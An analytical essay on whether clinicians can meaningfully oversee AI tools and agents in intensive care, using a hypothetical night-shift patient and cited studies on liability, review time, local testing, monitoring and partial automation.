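*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that relying on clinicians to oversee AI shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid lump with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right. A doctor who is fairly sure the tool is wrong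 therefore still has reasons to follow it.

In intensive care, the pressure to follow a tool's advice depends on the task. The night resident can reject a vasopressin draft for Mrs Pryce with one click and give the usual treatment. An intensivist would find it harder to discharge her after a tool had predicted a 12% risk of return or death, because the prediction would be in the record if she came back. A hospital could reduce the pressure by requiring the same explanation for accepting advice as for overriding it, though this would add paperwork.

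Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for this role. In a summary by his law school, Michigan Law, he describes them as often unavailable, ineffective or both. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* gives his reasons. Many clinicians are rushed and know little about how AI fails. Small or underfunded hospitals cannot afford to test a tool locally, so they rely on their clinicians, who tend to have even less time than clinicians elsewhere.

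Price also describes faults that nobody could see at the bedside. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well where its developers built it but failed at other hospitals, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor who reads one result at a time is very unlikely to notice this.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the Lancet, that review often becomes symbolic under time pressure and that a single reviewer cannot detect some harms to particular groups of patients. If a tool misses 10% of sepsis cases in one group and 5% in another, a doctor who sees 20 cases from each would expect two misses in the first group and one in the second. That difference is too small to make the doctor suspect a pattern, but the hospital's combined data could reveal it.

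They propose treating AI output as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. Moving liability would at least give those organisations a reason to pay for better checks. The clinical discussion is a less convincing remedy because it takes time that Abulibdeh and colleagues say clinicians lack.

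Another argument is that review can make a good tool worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to tests of complex medical reasoning in which AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI. If that held in practice, doctors would be overruling correct advice more often than wrong advice. But the article acknowledges that such tests do not cover the breadth of clinical work, and that many participants had never used an advanced language model.

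### What the clinician can still contribute

Those tests usually supply the facts, but at the bedside someone has to check whether the data are correct. The pressure of 58 on Mrs Pryce's monitor might be wrong because the sensor has slipped or the tubing has a kink. An agent reading the record gets 58 either way, but her nurse can look at the tubing and measure the pressure again with a cuff. An emergency physician told Darla and colleagues, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs." Better reasoning cannot fully correct for a false reading if nothing in the record suggests it is false.

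This supports having a person examine the patient, but not necessarily requiring a signature from someone who has only read the draft. If the intensivist signs from home, the review adds experience but no new examination of Mrs Pryce.

Accountability is another reason to keep a clinician in charge. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who is answerable for an important decision made with AI, ask that person to reconsider it, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. Software cannot be answerable in that sense. The critics reply that it is unfair to hold a doctor answerable who had no real chance of finding the mistake. Tambone and colleagues likewise reject the idea that signing off on an algorithm's output should settle who is responsible.

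A hospital could separate the two roles by naming a senior doctor who answers for the agent's use on the unit, while the resident answers only for clinical decisions they could reasonably check. Nobody knows how well this would work, because El Arab and colleagues found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

A clinician can also stop a treatment. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that oversight must let clinicians alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision. This protects patients even when sign-off has failed. If the resident misses a tenfold overdose in the draft, the nurse may see Mrs Pryce's fingers turning pale and stop the pump. But clinicians need practice to recognise such signs. One intensive care physician in Atlanta worried that doctors' examination skills were already declining, and heavier use of AI could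 weaken the skills the hospital relies on in an emergency.

In the 2025 expert consensus on AI in critical care, 22 specialists state that most tools remain poorly validated and untested in real settings, according to HealthExec's *AI in the ICU*. They call for a structured approach to introducing tools, continuous evaluation, and monitoring after release, and say that AI must not damage the relationship between patient and physician. These recommendations support caution but don't settle how much to rely on clinicians. They are compatible with requiring a clinician's signature on every draft, and also with a system in which clinicians review fewer outputs and the hospital tests its tools more thoroughly.

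### Four conditions on a night shift

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose a standard that requires more than a clinician's presence. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Mrs Pryce's resident would probably only partly meet these conditions.

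| Condition | At two in the morning | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The resident may not know how often the agent gets doses wrong, or which results it cannot see | Error rates for each kind of draft, and a list of missing data |
| Time | One resident covers twenty patients | Fewer drafts at night, and a second doctor on call |
| Authority | The resident can refuse the draft, but the nurse may only be able to object | A rule that lets the nurse pause an order until a doctor answers |
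| Ability to intervene | The resident can leave the draft unsigned or stop the pump, but may not be able to turn off the agent | A switch that the nurse in charge can use |

Time is the hardest to provide. If 60 of the unit's 200 daily drafts arrive during the twelve-hour night, reviewing them at the pace of the doctors in the London eye-tracking study would take 5.4 hours. At 30 seconds each, the review would take half an hour, but the resident would barely have time to open each chart. The hospital could hold non-urgent drafts, such as changes to the wording of a progress note, until morning so the resident could review perhaps ten urgent ones properly.

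*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of discharge from neonatal care, found that staff who recognised or escalated a concern did not necessarily control the final decision. Mrs Pryce's nurse has watched her for hours and may know more about her current condition than the resident does. If only the resident can refuse a draft, the hospital wastes some of that knowledge.

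All four conditions have to hold for the same draft. If a hospital met each condition for 90% of drafts, and failures were independent, it would meet all four for only about 66% (0.9⁴). In practice, failures would tend to coincide, because an inexperienced resident on a busy night lacks both knowledge and time. The overall figure would then be above 66%, but the poor reviews would be concentrated in the hours when the fewest people were around to notice a mistake.

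### Testing and monitoring the tool

Price wants regulators to test AI tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, as if the tools were meant for places with little medical expertise. Developers could then no longer assume that a doctor would correct a tool's mistakes. If a tool makes no dangerous error in n independent cases, its true rate of such errors is probably below 3 ÷ n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To show a rate below one in 1,000, a hospital would need 3,000 cases without a dangerous error. At 200 drafts a day, an agent running silently in Mrs Pryce's unit would produce 3,000 drafts in 15 days. Checking them at five minutes each would take specialists 250 hours.

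The obvious objection is that a tool can pass in one hospital and fail in the next, as in Price's own X-ray example. The Dutch discharge tool also did worse when it moved from Amsterdam to Leiden. A supplier can also change the model in an update, so earlier results may no longer apply. These are good reasons to test locally and repeat part of the test after each update, rather than rely on the night resident to catch the tool's errors. Small hospitals could share the cost of testing with others that use the same record system, though each would still have to check its own data.

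*From model failure to system harm* recommends that hospitals also test how staff respond when the tool gives incorrect advice and when it is deliberately set to withhold a recommendation. The second test would reveal errors of omission.

Once the tool is in use, the hospital can monitor patients' outcomes and how often staff override the tool's advice. *From model failure to system harm* proposes deciding in advance how to respond to a bad result, such as by changing the alert threshold, narrowing the tool's use or withdrawing it. Otherwise, a hospital that has paid for a tool may keep finding reasons to delay its response.

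Monitoring detects harm only after some patients have suffered it, and small units may not detect it at all. If a unit admits 1,000 patients a year and 20% usually die, chance can move the annual figure by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. A tool that raised deaths to 22% would kill 20 more people a year, and the unit could easily mistake this for bad luck. Overrides, corrected doses and infusions that a nurse stops give earlier signals. These are often hard to interpret, because overrides may rise when the tool gets worse or when new residents distrust it, but a sudden change shows the hospital where to look. Pooling results from many hospitals would also help detect smaller effects on deaths.

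### Reviewing fewer cases and automating some tasks

Clinicians could concentrate on the cases that most need them. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a tool for prostate scans that works partly without a radiologist. It sends uncertain scans to manual review, and users can send others, for example when the image quality is poor. A second reading can often wait in radiology, but the uncertain cases in intensive care may also be the most urgent.

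Suppose software flags 40 of the unit's 200 daily drafts as uncertain, including six of the ten wrong ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors among them, between four and five wrong drafts still take effect each day. A quick look at all 200 that catches 60% of errors misses four, so the two methods give similar protection here. In practice, a clinician still has to sign every order, and the unflagged drafts would get the quick look.

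The weakness is that a model can be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. If an agent left out Mrs Pryce's blood thinner in this way, the software would not flag the summary. Price suggests auditing random samples, which can include such cases. If four of the 160 unflagged drafts each day were wrong, checking ten at random would find an error about once every four days. These checks would directly protect very few patients, but they would show the hospital whether the flags still worked.

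A bolder proposal is to drop routine review for some reliable tools. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed data scientists in several rounds and interviewed 61 physicians and nurses about six core tasks in intensive care. Both groups favoured full automation for monitoring patient data, with people stepping in to deal with problems. They wanted people and AI to share documentation, analysis, prescribing and diagnosis, and did not want AI to take over contact with patients.

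The study's recommendations depend on whether clinicians can interpret, predict and control a tool. If they cannot, and the tool is less reliable than people, hospitals should either not rely on it or stop holding clinicians accountable for its results. If they cannot, but the tool is at least as reliable as people, hospitals should consider letting it work alone. A doctor who cannot judge the tool's advice may reject it for bad reasons as often as for good ones.

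Much of this rests on opinion from before hospitals had today's AI agents. The paper also reports 19 data scientists, but it describes one expert as 9.1% of the panel and two as 18.2%, which fits a panel of 11. One data scientist defended automated monitoring by arguing that patients would not die if the system sometimes failed. In an intensive care unit, however, a monitor that misses falling blood pressure for ten minutes could contribute to a death.

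A more serious objection is that a system that is reliable on average can still make rare, disastrous errors, and without routine review there may be nobody to notice them. Fixed limits partly address this, because a policy engine can refuse a dose outside the permitted range even when nobody is checking. In Mrs Pryce's unit, replacing potassium from an approved table would be a plausible first task to run without routine review. Choosing vasopressin is a poor candidate, because the decision depends on why her blood pressure is low, and 90% of the data scientists thought prescribing would always need a person.
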